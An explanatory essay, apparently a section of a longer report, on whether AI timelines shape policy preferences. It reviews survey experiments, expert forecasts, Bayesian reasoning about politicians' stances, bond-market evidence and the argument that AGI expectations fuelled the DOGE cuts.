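Some advocates of a pause say that their policy, too, is right on any timeline, because companies should not build dangerous AI until they know how to control it, however long that takes. But timelines affect both the benefits and the drawbacks of a pause. A pause begun 30 years too early would sacrifice decades of progress in medicine, and researchers would spend those decades studying systems unlike the dangerous ones. The claim is more plausible for a conditional pause, which would begin only when models showed certain abilities, though its supporters would have to agree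 on how to test for them.

Sullivan and Feldman's own list of priorities that hold across most of their worlds includes computing power, energy, scientific talent, alliances and risk management. Lifland could accept all their forecasts and still object to adding computing power if it brought dangerous AI closer. Their list is robust to uncertainty about AI's progress, but only for people who think a stronger American AI industry makes the world safer.

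A government could instead pass a law that lets regulators adjust the rules in response to events. Under Amodei's proposal, an agency could lengthen the waiting period substantially if progress became more dangerous. Congress would no longer need to predict the date, but it would have to give officials broad power over the industry and trust them to use it well. Ball has warned that interest groups would capture a central AI regulator to protect jobs from competition, and knowing when AI will arrive would not resolve that concern.

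## What do surveys and experiments show about timelines and policy preferences?

In an experiment by the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang, telling Americans that transformative AI is coming sooner did little to change which policies they supported. Surveys of economists, AI specialists and the public also suggest that people's policy views depend on much more than how fast they expect AI to improve. But the evidence is limited, because few researchers have asked the same people about both their timelines and their policy views.

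### Telling people a date

In March 2024, Menon and Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults and randomly assigned them to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected advances in machine learning and robotics to threaten jobs ranging from software engineer and legal clerk to teacher and nurse. One group read that this would happen by 2026, another by 2030 and the third by 2060. The control group read nothing about timelines. Everyone then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, said how worried they were about losing work, and gave their views on several policies.

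According to the abstract of Menon and Zhang's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (UC Merced, 2025), reading forecasts of shorter timelines generally did not make people more concerned about losing their jobs or more supportive of a universal basic income, limits on automation or funding for job retraining. The three groups that read a forecast were, when combined, more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but they wanted the same policies.

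UC Merced's press release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), adds that people who read a forecast expected automation somewhat sooner, although the forecast's date made no meaningful difference. It also says people given shorter timelines were slightly more anxious, which is hard to reconcile with the abstract. The press release itself reports that only the 2060 forecast significantly increased worry about job loss.

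That result is odd, because a forecast for 2060 should be the least alarming of the three. ScienceBlog's *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears* reports that the 2060 forecast made people more worried about losing their jobs within a decade than the 2026 forecast did. Menon and Zhang suggest that people found 2060 more believable. In March 2024, someone whose office had changed little might well have dismissed a warning that AI could replace them within three years.

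Chance is another possible explanation. If none of the three forecasts affected worry, and the tests were independent, there would still be about a one in seven chance that at least one would appear to have an effect at the usual 5% significance level. Menon and Zhang also measured several other outcomes, which made a surprising result by chance more likely.

The experiment could also have missed a modest effect on policy views, such as an increase of three or four points in support for a basic income. If the groups were equal in size, each had about 610 people. When half of the population supports a policy, two random groups of that size can easily differ by five points by chance. The results are still evidence against a large effect.

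The same messages might have a different effect today. Since March 2024, people have had more time to use AI at work, and a warning about 2030 now refers to a date less than four years away. Menon and Zhang note, however, that their results fit a wider body of research in which making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies to reduce it.

### Hearing a date and believing it

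Menon and Zhang measured how much people's policy views change when someone tells them a date for AI, not how much those views would change if people really came to expect AI at that date. A few sentences in an online survey may barely alter what people expect, so the message can have little effect on policy views even if the belief would have a large one.

If a message affects policy views only by changing when people expect AI, the two effects have a simple relationship:

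effect of expecting AI one year sooner = change in policy support ÷ number of years by which the expected date moves.

Suppose a message makes people expect AI one year sooner on average and raises support for a basic income by one percentage point. An experiment of this size would almost certainly not detect that increase. But if each additional year had the same effect, moving someone's expected date from 2050 to 2030 would make them 20 percentage points more likely to support a basic income.

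This calculation would be unreliable for Menon and Zhang's messages, because the messages probably affected more than people's timelines. A forecast of 2026 could make readers distrust the experts, and those readers might then worry less about AI in general. The 2060 forecast could make readers think seriously about automation for the first time, even if they ignored the date. Menon and Zhang did not vary the credibility of the forecasters, so they could not separate these possibilities.

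A correlation between timelines and policy views would not show how timelines affect those views. Suppose a survey found that people with short timelines were more opposed to regulation. Many of them might be software engineers who follow AI closely and already disliked regulation for other reasons. Persuading a nurse that AI was five years away would not give her those other reasons to oppose regulation.

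### Telling people what AI will do

Messages that describe AI's effects can change policy views. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026), in *Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue*, surveyed 11,418 people in the US, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They preregistered the experiment, recording their plans in advance, which makes it harder to select favourable results afterwards.

Some participants read an invented political statement about automation and AI. The optimistic version predicted higher productivity and new jobs, and promised policies to promote the technology. The pessimistic version predicted fewer jobs and worse working conditions, and promised to protect workers. A balanced version combined the two. In the control group, which read no statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene on automation and AI. The statements changed people's answers by these amounts:

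| Statement | Wanted politicians to intervene | Mentioned job losses when explaining their view |
|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | −2.6 points | −2.9 points |
| Balanced | +4.0 points | +5.5 points |
| Pessimistic | +6.7 points | +12.1 points |

Battiston and colleagues found that all three statements, even the optimistic one, slightly increased support for regulation, redistribution and education. The pessimistic statement produced more support for a robot tax than the optimistic one. The optimistic and balanced statements increased support for innovation tax credits.

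Comparing the two experiments doesn't establish that people respond to what AI will do and not to when it will do it, because the experiments also differ in other ways. Battiston and colleagues had more than four times as many people in each group, so they could detect smaller effects. Their statements also promised particular policies, and some readers may have been responding to those promises, whereas Menon and Zhang's texts gave only a forecast.

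Stating support also takes little effort. About 43% of the participants said they would sign a petition on AI and automation, but only around 3% of the sample followed the link and signed one. Reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign. A message can therefore change what people say they want without making them more likely to act.

Seeing AI do one's own work may be more persuasive than reading about it. Battiston and colleagues describe an experiment by Anelli and colleagues (2025), who showed workers videos of language models performing the most frequent core task of their occupation. The videos affected support for restrictive policies, such as an automation tax and AI regulation, but not for ordinary redistribution. If AI progress affects people in the same way, their policy views could change quickly once AI reaches their workplace,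 even though earlier forecasts had not changed them.

### Similar forecasts, different policies

Comparing experts with the public also helps show how closely forecasts and policy views are related. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the US public. The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents eight hours on average.

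Participants considered three scenarios for what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a useful assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a capable PhD student and can do about half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI works as a collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take up to five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere a human can.
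- **Rapid:** AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

The slow, moderate and rapid scenarios describe what AI can do, not how widely it is used. An ability counts only if AI can do the task as cheaply and reliably as people do. On average, economists gave the slow scenario a 38.6% chance, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%.

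The table shows each group's median forecast for yearly GDP growth, averaged over 2025–2029 and 2045–2049. The "if rapid" columns give the forecasts if the rapid scenario comes true by 2030.

| Group | Chance of moderate or rapid progress | Growth, late 2020s | If rapid | Growth, late 2040s | If rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI specialists | 62% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
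| Superforecasters | 55% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
| Public | 59% | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The 3.5% figure for economists comes from the version the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago published in March 2026. It gives extra weight to groups of economists who were less likely to take part, such as North Americans and those with long careers. The unweighted figure is 4.0%. The abstract Karger and colleagues published through the National Bureau of Economic Research gives "around 4%" for experts in general, apparently because that figure includes the AI specialists.

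Even economists who imagined the rapid scenario therefore expected growth rates that the US has seen before. In their written answers, they said that slow diffusion, ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips would limit growth. But they expected large effects on work. In the rapid scenario, the median economist predicted that the share of adults working or looking for work would fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050. Karger and colleagues attribute roughly half of that fall, or about 10 million people, to AI.

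The participants then said whether they supported each of six policies:

| Policy | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining worth up to $25,000 a year for two years | 71.8% | 69.2% | 76.3% | 78.5% |
| Unemployment benefits of 75% of previous pay for up to 18 months | 62.3% | 55.8% | 63.2% | 64.0% |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | 37.4% | 34.6% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
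| "Manhattan Project for AI": about $120 billion a year in federal spending | 55.8% or 34.6% | 55.8% or 34.6% | 21.1% | 44.6% |
| Tax on the electricity used by large AI computing centres | 30.5% | 42.3% | 44.7% | 55.2% |
| Guaranteed federal job at $15 an hour or more | 13.7% | 34.6% | 28.9% | 57.1% |

Two entries in the Manhattan Project row are uncertain. According to the paper's text, 55.8% of economists supported the project, but the chart seems to show 55.8% support among AI specialists and 34.6% among economists.

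The job guarantee is the clearest case of people with similar forecasts preferring different policies. The public and the economists assigned almost the same probability to moderate or rapid AI progress, and their growth forecasts for the late 2020s were nearly identical. Yet the public was about four times as likely to support guaranteed jobs, a gap far too large to be a fluke of the small sample. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, 56.8% of economists opposed the job guarantee.

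Economists considered more than growth and employment when choosing policies. They expected the job guarantee to bring more people into the labour force than any of the other five policies, but liked it least. 62.3% supported better unemployment benefits, which they expected to have no effect on growth or the size of the labour force. Some saw the benefits as a way to keep society stable. Their policy views seem to depend heavily on what they think government should do.

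The funding method also matters. The basic income came with a 15% tax on all goods and services, and many economists gave that tax as a reason to reject the proposal. Someone who wanted a basic income funded by taxing AI companies would have had to either support a tax they disliked or oppose a benefit they favoured.

Karger and colleagues also asked people which policies they supported without specifying a scenario. The answers therefore reflect people's uncertainty about AI, and might have been different if they had known that rapid progress was coming. Economists expected retraining to raise labour force participation by half a percentage point in general, but by a full point in the rapid scenario. But several doubted that retraining could keep up if AI advanced faster than workers could learn. Some participants thought rapid progress would make a basic income inevitable.

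The expert samples may also be unrepresentative. Only about 3% of the invited experts completed the survey, and the economists who did were younger and more often European than those invited. Weighting can correct for age or location, but not for any difference in views between experts who were willing to spend eight hours thinking about AI and those who weren't.

### Where the forecasters disagree

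Economists who predict different growth rates may disagree about how fast AI will progress or about what effects that progress will have. Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that most disagreement was about the speed of progress. Karger and colleagues used variance, a measure of how widely possible outcomes are spread around their average, and concluded that most of it was about the effects.

They calculated it in these steps:

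1. They fitted a curve to each person's forecast of growth, showing how likely that person thought each growth rate was. They fitted another curve to the same person's forecast for the rapid scenario.
2. They used the two curves, and the chance the person gave to rapid progress, to work out what the person must expect if progress is slow or moderate. They treated slow and moderate progress as a single scenario.
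3. They combined everyone's curves. The result is like picking an economist at random, then picking a scenario using that economist's probabilities, and then picking a growth rate from that economist's curve for the scenario.
4. They divided the variance of the combined forecast according to where it came from.

Some of the variance comes from differences between the scenarios, because average growth is higher if AI progress is rapid. The rest is variance within each scenario, since people would remain unsure about growth even if they knew how capable AI would be. Karger and colleagues then split each part into individuals' uncertainty and disagreement between people.

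They illustrate the method with two invented forecasters. One gives rapid progress a 40% chance and expects it to bring growth of 8%, compared with 2% otherwise. The other gives it a 10% chance and expects 6%, compared with 2.4%. Here the scenario matters enormously, as the first column of numbers shows. The real economists were very different:

| Source of variance | Invented pair, growth | Economists, growth in 2030 | Economists, labour force participation in 2050 |
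|---|---|---|---|
| Each person's uncertainty about the outcome within a scenario | 7.8% | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement about the outcome within a scenario | 3.1% | 16.1% | 39.7% |
| Each person's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 78% | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement about how likely each scenario is | 11% | 0.3% | 0.2% |

For growth in 2030, differences between the scenarios account for only 5.1% of the variance. Economists' disagreement about growth within a scenario accounts for 16.1%, more than 50 times as much as their disagreement about how likely rapid progress is. Nearly all of the rest comes from each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario.

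Because variance uses squared distances, these percentages exaggerate the differences. Taking square roots of the variances converts them to percentage points of growth. An economist's own uncertainty within a scenario is about 1.3 points, disagreement about growth within a scenario is about 0.6 points, and disagreement about the chance of rapid progress is less than 0.1 points.

The 0.3% figure does not mean that economists agree about how fast AI will improve. A quarter of them gave the rapid scenario a chance of 20% or more, and another quarter gave it 6.7% or less. With only two scenarios, the contribution of this disagreement to the variance of growth is

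variance of p × D²,

where p is the chance that each economist gives to rapid progress, and D is the gap in average growth between rapid progress and slower progress. The published shares imply that D is only about one percentage point. Economists can therefore disagree widely about p without it making much difference to their growth forecasts.

The conclusion would be different for people who expect AI to transform growth. If everyone thought rapid progress would add ten percentage points to growth instead of one, and the economists' other answers stayed the same, disagreement about the chance of rapid progress would contribute 100 times as much variance. It would then be roughly twice as important as disagreement about growth within a scenario. Cunningham could therefore be right about a debate among people who expect explosive growth from advanced AI, even if he is wrong about economists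 in general.

The scenarios are also broad, so two economists who both imagined the rapid scenario might have pictured quite different machines, and the calculation would count that difference as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues think this problem is small because the written answers showed a fairly consistent understanding of the scenarios. They accept, though, that their sample may not include the people who expect the fastest progress.

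Another survey supports the idea that economists' growth forecasts depend little on the speed of AI progress. In February 2026, a separate expert panel answered some of the same questions. The panel's median economist gave the rapid scenario a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main survey, but predicted the same 2.5% growth for the late 2020s. The two groups contained different people, so this doesn't show how one economist's growth forecast would change if they came to expect faster AI progress.

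An economist's AI timeline is therefore a poor guide to whether they expect economic growth from AI to help pay for public debt. It would be more useful to ask how much growth they expect once AI is highly capable.

### Asking the same people about both

None of these studies reports, among its main findings, how closely individuals' timelines relate to their policy views. Karger and colleagues collected much of the data needed for this comparison, since the same people gave probabilities for the three scenarios and their views on six policies. They also asked whether AI's effects by 2050 would call for minor adjustments to existing policy, major new programmes or a transformation of economic institutions. But their main policy results compare professions rather than people with different timelines.

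The expert samples are too small for a precise answer. Among 69 economists, a correlation weaker than about 0.24 would be hard to tell apart from chance. Among the 401 members of the public, that threshold drops to about 0.1, so a larger public survey would be the better place to start.

The choice of question would also matter. Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza surveyed 1,026 Swedes between June and October 2024 for *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025). Only 28.4% expected AI ever to do all types of jobs as well as humans, and most of those who did thought it was more than 20 years away. But 40.9% thought AI would cause a major rise in unemployment, and 33.9% expected superintelligent machines beyond human control. Many people evidently expect severe effects from AI without expecting AGI, so researchers who asked only for an AGI date would misclassify them as unconcerned.

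A good study would ask a large sample for the full range of dates they consider plausible, what they expect AI to do, and which policies they want at different speeds of progress. It would also survey the same people again over several years. If someone's timeline shortened and their policy views then changed, that would be better evidence that timelines affect policy views than a comparison between different people. The cause would still be uncertain, because the news that shortened the person's timeline may also have made AI seem more dangerous or more useful, and either could have changed their policy views.

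## Can a policy stance reveal someone's timeline?

Most politicians never publish an AI timeline, so anyone who wants to know what a politician expects has to guess from what he or she supports. The usual argument goes like this:

1. This official supports cutting the deficit.
2. Nobody who believed AGI was near would support cutting the deficit.
3. Therefore, this official doesn't believe AGI is near.

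The argument is valid, so whether it succeeds depends on whether step 2 is true. An official could sincerely hold a short timeline and still want to cut federal spending. Elon Musk has predicted AGI within a few years and also led DOGE, the drive to make such cuts, but this doesn't by itself show that his prediction was insincere.

### Why someone with a short timeline might cut the deficit

A short timeline gives someone a reason to ignore the debt only if they also expect fast, taxable growth and interest rates that lag behind that growth. Many people don't expect this combination. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, describes "economic skeptics" who disagree about when the technology will arrive but expect it to transform the economy only in the 2040s or later.

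The official's values may also determine their position regardless of when they expect AGI. Someone who wants a smaller government for its own sake, or who thinks it wrong to leave debts to the next generation, will favour cuts whether AGI is three years away or fifty.

Other officials would cut the deficit as insurance. The adviser Ben, who sees a 35% chance of no transformative AI by the end of 2050, can think AI will probably make the cuts unnecessary and still want them, just as people insure houses they don't expect to burn down.

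An official's job can also keep her from expressing her own views. A junior minister has to defend the government's budget or resign, and a legislator often has to accept or reject hundreds of measures in a single vote. Even a finance minister who is free to set policy may promise fiscal discipline in public while expecting an AI boom, because she fears that lenders will charge more to a government that sounds careless.

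Finally, the official may never have compared the two beliefs. A senator can be convinced by a briefing that AI will do most office work by 2032, then spend the same day working on a 75-year Social Security projection that assumes it won't. An observer who notices the conflict may conclude that he didn't believe the briefing, but it is at least as likely that nobody asked him to compare it with the projection.

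### How much a stance changes the odds

A policy stance can be evidence about someone's timeline without proving what it is. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance that an official has a short timeline, and that 30% of people with short timelines favour cutting the deficit, compared with 50% of everyone else. If she learns that the official favours cutting it, she should lower her estimate from 20% to about 13%.

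Out of 1,000 officials like this one, 200 would have short timelines, and 60 of those would favour the cuts. Of the other 800, 400 would favour the cuts. So 60 of the 460 supporters, or 13%, would have short timelines. The observer should lower her estimate from 20% to 13%, but that drop is too small to conclude that the official doesn't believe in AGI.

The same calculation works with odds:

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

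The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the official has a short timeline, divided by its probability if he doesn't. Here it is 30/50, or 0.6. The odds fall from 0.25 (20 to 80) to 0.15, which is a probability of 13%, as before. The three-step argument assumes that the ratio is zero. If only 5% of people with short timelines favoured the cuts, the ratio would be 0.1 and the probability would fall to about 2%, but drawing that conclusion requires knowing that the real figure is that low.

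Nobody has published figures comparing support for cutting the deficit among people with short timelines and everyone else, and it is unclear which group supports it more. People with short timelines might, because they want the government to have room to borrow when AI puts people out of work. If 50% of them supported cutting the deficit, compared with 30% of everyone else, learning that someone supports it would raise the probability that they have a short timeline from 20% to 29%.

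The answer also depends on the observer's initial estimate. Someone who already thought it 60% likely that the official had a short timeline would lower that estimate only to 47% after learning the official's stance. Two observers can therefore agree on how strong the stance is as evidence and still disagree about how likely the official is to have a short timeline.

The next table keeps the starting point at 20% and varies the evidence. All the percentages are invented.

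| What the observer learns | Share of people with short timelines who would do this | Share of others | Probability of a short timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| The official favours cutting the deficit | 30% | 50% | 13% |
| The official doesn't favour it | 70% | 50% | 26% |
| The official favours it, in a party where almost everyone does | 85% | 90% | 19% |
| The official gives up a secure career to prepare for AI | 20% | 2% | 71% |
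| The official keeps the secure career | 80% | 98% | 17% |

Once we know an official's party, the stance is almost no evidence about their timeline, because party membership already explains most of their support. Adding more stances doesn't help much either. Five independent pieces of evidence, each with a likelihood ratio of 0.6, would cut the probability from 20% to about 2%. But if an official favours lower spending, a later retirement age, smaller subsidies and a balanced budget, all four stances probably come from one belief about government, so together they are little more evidence than one alone.

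The observer can infer far more from the career change, since it requires a large sacrifice that few people would make for any reason other than short timelines. She can infer very little from its absence, because most people with short timelines don't change careers either. Other actions that require large sacrifices also tend to be much more useful for identifying people with short timelines than for ruling them out.

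A stance is also more informative if it depends directly on a date. A senator who wants a payment scheme for displaced workers ready by 2028, and names AI as the reason, has nearly stated a timeline. The size of the deficit is a much vaguer clue. A switch to 30-year bonds would be a better one, because it pays off if a boom comes sooner than lenders expect. But cautious officials also like long bonds, so an observer would need to know the reason for the switch.

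### Companies that spend as if AI were coming

Large investments look like stronger evidence of someone's timeline than speeches, since an executive who is wrong about AI can ruin the company. Wachter and Wachter (2026) report in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* that the five biggest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital projects in 2025, and that forecasts for 2026 are roughly double that. They warn that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match the spending.

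Spending on this scale is hard to explain unless the firms expect AI to be very profitable. But AI could be very profitable and still change the economy far less than the Industrial Revolution did, and companies also have reason to build because their rivals are building. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI*, a forum post by the economist Caleb Maresca, quotes Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, predicting that companies will build too much because "everybody's going to race". A chief executive who thought AGI was 20 years off might still join a race she expected to be wasteful if staying out meant losing customers.

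### The argument from interest rates

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) apply the same kind of reasoning to investors. If investors expected transformative AI, long-term real interest rates would be very high. Those rates were low when Chow and colleagues first made the argument.

Transformative AI here means AI that either makes the world economy grow by more than 30% a year or wipes out humanity. Expecting either outcome would push interest rates up, because people who expect to be far richer have less reason to save, as in the Ramsey relation, and people who expect to be dead have none. That makes interest rates a more useful signal than share prices, which extinction would lower and rapid growth might raise or lower.

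Chow and colleagues support the link between growth and rates with data on inflation-linked bonds from the US, the UK, Australia and Canada, where higher real rates tended to come before faster growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. They found a similar relationship using inflation forecasts from 89 countries. But all of this evidence comes from economies growing at ordinary speeds, so it can't confirm how real rates would behave before growth of 30%.

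In their original forum post, Chow and colleagues drew two possible conclusions from low interest rates. Either transformative AI is unlikely in the next 30 to 50 years, or markets are badly underestimating how soon it will come. So a person with a short timeline can accept the argument and say that the market is wrong.

Rates have risen since then. In the Mercatus Center interview *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 or 25 years but still within the historical range. He thinks a rate at that level rules out only the most radical scenario on a short timeline. Growth of 5% a year, which would be astounding by American standards, would be hard to detect in interest rates.

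Even the radical scenario is harder to rule out than it looks. Take a bond that makes one payment in 30 years, and suppose its real interest rate would be 1% if there were no prospect of transformative AI. Investors then come to believe there is a probability p that the payment will be worthless to them, because by then they will be either dead or so rich that extra money makes no difference. They will pay less for the bond by the fraction p, and its interest rate becomes

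1.01/(1 − p)^(1/30) − 1.

| Chance that the payment will be worthless (p) | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% |
| 20% | 1.8% |
| 50% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 9.1% |

Halving the price of the bond adds only 2.4 percentage points to the rate, because the loss is spread over 30 years. On these assumptions, a rate of 2.75% would be consistent with investors seeing a 40% chance of extinction or extreme abundance by the mid-2050s. I wouldn't infer that from the rate, since the 1% starting point is a guess and many other things, including government borrowing and data-centre investment, also affect rates. But the calculation shows that interest rates can much more easily rule out that investors are nearly certain of such an outcome than that they consider it a serious possibility.

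Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory, objecting that economic growth "is not really one thing". If growth only gave people more of what they already buy, an extra dollar would matter less to them each year. But AI might also create things nobody can buy today, such as a treatment that adds 20 healthy years of life. People who expected that might save more, so interest rates might not rise.

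AI's effect on interest rates also depends on who gains from it. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) quotes the abstract of a paper by Maresca in which AI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In such a model, the people who set the price of safe bonds need not be the ones who gain from AI. If they expect their wages to fall while shareholders prosper, they have a strong reason to save, which pushes rates down. Maresca's earlier *Strategic Wealth Accumulation* (2025) models households building up wealth before AI arrives and finds that their expectations could push interest rates up significantly. Because the same economist can get either result by changing the assumptions, the level of interest rates is weak evidence about anyone's timeline.

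### What happens to bonds when a new model comes out

Changes in interest rates might be easier to interpret than their level. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025, revised July 2026), Andrews and Farboodi studied US government bonds around 30 dates on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took transformative AI seriously and the usual theory was right, impressive releases should have raised yields, the interest rates that bonds pay at their current prices.

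Yields fell instead, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds, and the drop lasted about six weeks. To check whether this was due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years and counted how often the change was as large as the real one.

They then used Metaculus to separate good news about AI progress from bad. The median forecast for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. Yields fell by a statistically significant amount only around the 17 releases where the forecast moved earlier. Over the 15 trading days on either side of a release, chance would produce a result that strong less than 1% of the time, even after a correction for testing many bonds. A different test, which allows for AI companies timing their releases in response to each other, gave 3%. With 30 days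 on either side, that test gave 12%, which is too high to rule out chance.

In the simplest economic model, each release lowered investors' forecast of annual consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to almost 1.5 points, which is most of the growth in a normal year. Alternatively, each release lowered the yearly chance investors assigned to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 percentage points. It would be strange if investors saw AI improving faster than expected and concluded that it mattered less. Andrews and Farboodi also find the numbers surprisingly large and consider several other explanations.

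One explanation for falling yields is that AI makes wealthy people wealthier, and they save much of the gain in safe bonds. Kung, Lustig and Paron offer another in *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. They think good news about AI makes government debt safer, because faster growth raises tax revenue much more than spending. They estimate that an extra 0.1 percentage points of productivity growth a year would add $1.3 trillion to the value of US government debt. In their view, yields fall because investors expect AI to help pay the debt, which is almost the opposite of expecting slower growth.

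If that were the main reason, insurance against a US government default should also have become cheaper, but Andrews and Farboodi found little change in its price around the releases. Kung, Lustig and Paron also admit that their explanation depends on Congress not using the extra revenue for tax cuts.

The choice of releases also matters. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), by Daniel Björkegren, finds that yields rise around releases of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. But Andrews and Farboodi's results change little when they add Meta and DeepSeek, which both released open-weight models, so the two studies are not fully consistent.

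Model releases also don't explain why interest rates have gone up. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?*, estimated the natural rate, the real short-term rate that would prevail once temporary shocks had passed. Their estimates rose by about one percentage point from their lows in 2020 and 2021. But the changes in the three days around each of 26 AI releases add up to a fall of 0.23 to 0.35 points. News about government deficits accounted for about a fifth of the rise, and Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle.

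Three-day windows around releases would miss a lot of AI news, including most announcements about data-centre spending. A Reuters columnist suggested in 2026 that long-term bond markets may finally be adjusting to those spending plans, although inflation from higher oil prices was also pushing yields up. So investors may well be responding to AI, but we can't infer their timelines from that response, let alone a particular senator's.

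### People who have stopped saving for retirement

A few people have said that AI has changed their financial plans. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which warns that advanced AI could kill everyone, told The Atlantic in 2025 that he didn't put money into a retirement account because he didn't expect the world to be around. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told the magazine that he expected everything to be automated by the time he could use retirement savings, if people were still here.

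These remarks are much better evidence of a short timeline than a vote on the deficit, because both men named AI as the reason. Acting on the remarks could be expensive. If savings earn 5% a year after inflation, someone who stops saving $10,000 a year at 40 and starts again at 50 will have about $260,000 less at 65.

But anyone can easily claim to neglect their pension, and listeners can't see what else the speaker owns. Someone with a valuable house or shares in an AI company gives up little by neglecting a pension. Soares and Hendrycks also run organisations that warn about AI, so a striking personal example helps their cause, though that doesn't make them insincere. Both had already stated their fears many times. Their remarks therefore add less to what people already knew about them than the same remark from a finance minister would.

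A few quotations can't show how common it is for researchers to stop saving for retirement because they expect AGI soon. Journalists have an obvious reason to quote someone who has stopped, and little reason to quote a colleague who expects AGI just as soon but still pays into a pension.

That colleague isn't necessarily a hypocrite. If her employer matches every dollar she puts in, saving can be worthwhile even with a 50% chance that the money will be useless. She may also be saving in case AI takes her job. In Maresca's 2025 model, people accept lower returns on their investments to have more wealth when AI arrives. Her pension contributions therefore don't prove that she has a long timeline, and may even reflect a short one.

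## Was belief in imminent AGI behind the DOGE cuts?

President Trump created the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE) when he returned to office in January 2025, and Elon Musk was its public leader until May. Its staff cancelled contracts and grants, pushed agencies to shrink their workforces and helped dismantle USAID, the foreign aid agency. Many of the across-the-board staff cuts included critical employees whom the government then had to rehire (Fortune, 2026). Musk later called the project only "somewhat successful" and said he should have worked on his companies instead (Barrow, 2025).

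In March 2025, while DOGE was under way, Feeney (2025) found supporters and opponents alike unsure whether Trump and Musk wanted to balance the budget, reduce regulation, make government more efficient or attack Trump's enemies. The political scientist Henry Farrell suggested another reason for DOGE, that some people around it expected AGI to make much of the government unnecessary within a couple of years.

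### Farrell's evidence

Farrell's most direct evidence in *Should AGI-preppers embrace DOGE?* is a single conversation he reports having with someone close to DOGE, though not formally part of it, after Trump had announced the project but before it properly got going. Farrell told this person that tearing out the government's ability to make decisions would leave America less able to act in the world. The person replied, in Farrell's paraphrase, "so what? We'll have AGI by late 2026."

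Farrell developed the argument with Cosma Shalizi in "AI as Social Technology", a paper he introduced in May 2026 in Programmable Mutter's *How AI Madness Helped Fuel DOGE*. The paper gives a slightly different version of the conversation. In it, one speaker worries that firing large numbers of experts could harm national security, and the reply includes the added claim that the government would have to eliminate most of those jobs anyway once AGI arrived.

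The conversation shows that this argument was circulating near DOGE before the cuts began, so it wasn't an excuse invented afterwards. But the people who chose the cuts may not have believed it. Farrell doesn't name the person, who had no formal role, and one person's view is weak evidence of how common the belief was.

He also cites a WIRED report that one of DOGE's main ambitions was to pull as much government information as possible into a large AI model. He and Shalizi add in their paper that DOGE used language models and AI agents for many open-ended tasks, often very badly. But someone who didn't expect AGI until 2060 could also want a model that searches government records. The bad results suggest DOGE had too much confidence in today's AI tools, which is different from expecting AGI soon.

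Farrell and Shalizi's broader argument is that people who think a bureaucracy exists to carry out its leader's programme will see officials who delay or resist as the problem and obedient AI as the solution. Before he joined the White House in 2025, Dean Ball wrote that managers would be able to give an order to millions of AI agents at once. He observed that this technology was arriving just as Trump's party was claiming absolute presidential control over the executive branch, and that such control might be more possible by the end of Trump's term than anyone had imagined. Ball was describing a possibility and didn't work for DOGE. The appeal of obedient software also doesn't depend much on AGI, because a president who distrusts his officials could want to replace them with much weaker systems.

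Farrell and Shalizi write that speculation about AGI "helped inspire" DOGE but was not solely to blame, because "there are many overlapping causes".

### Does a short timeline justify firing people now?

Farrell argues that radical changes like DOGE "follow naturally" from expecting AGI soon. On this reasoning, if AI will be smarter than Nobel Prize winners by 2027, as Dario Amodei has predicted, there is little reason to keep large agencies to fund human scientists. Yet Amodei wants the government to test AI models and block dangerous ones, which would require expert staff. He thinks the arrival of powerful AI gives some agencies more to do, so his forecast doesn't lead him to Farrell's conclusion.

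One reader of Programmable Mutter asked why workers whose jobs AI really would replace should be fired now if AGI is a year or two away.

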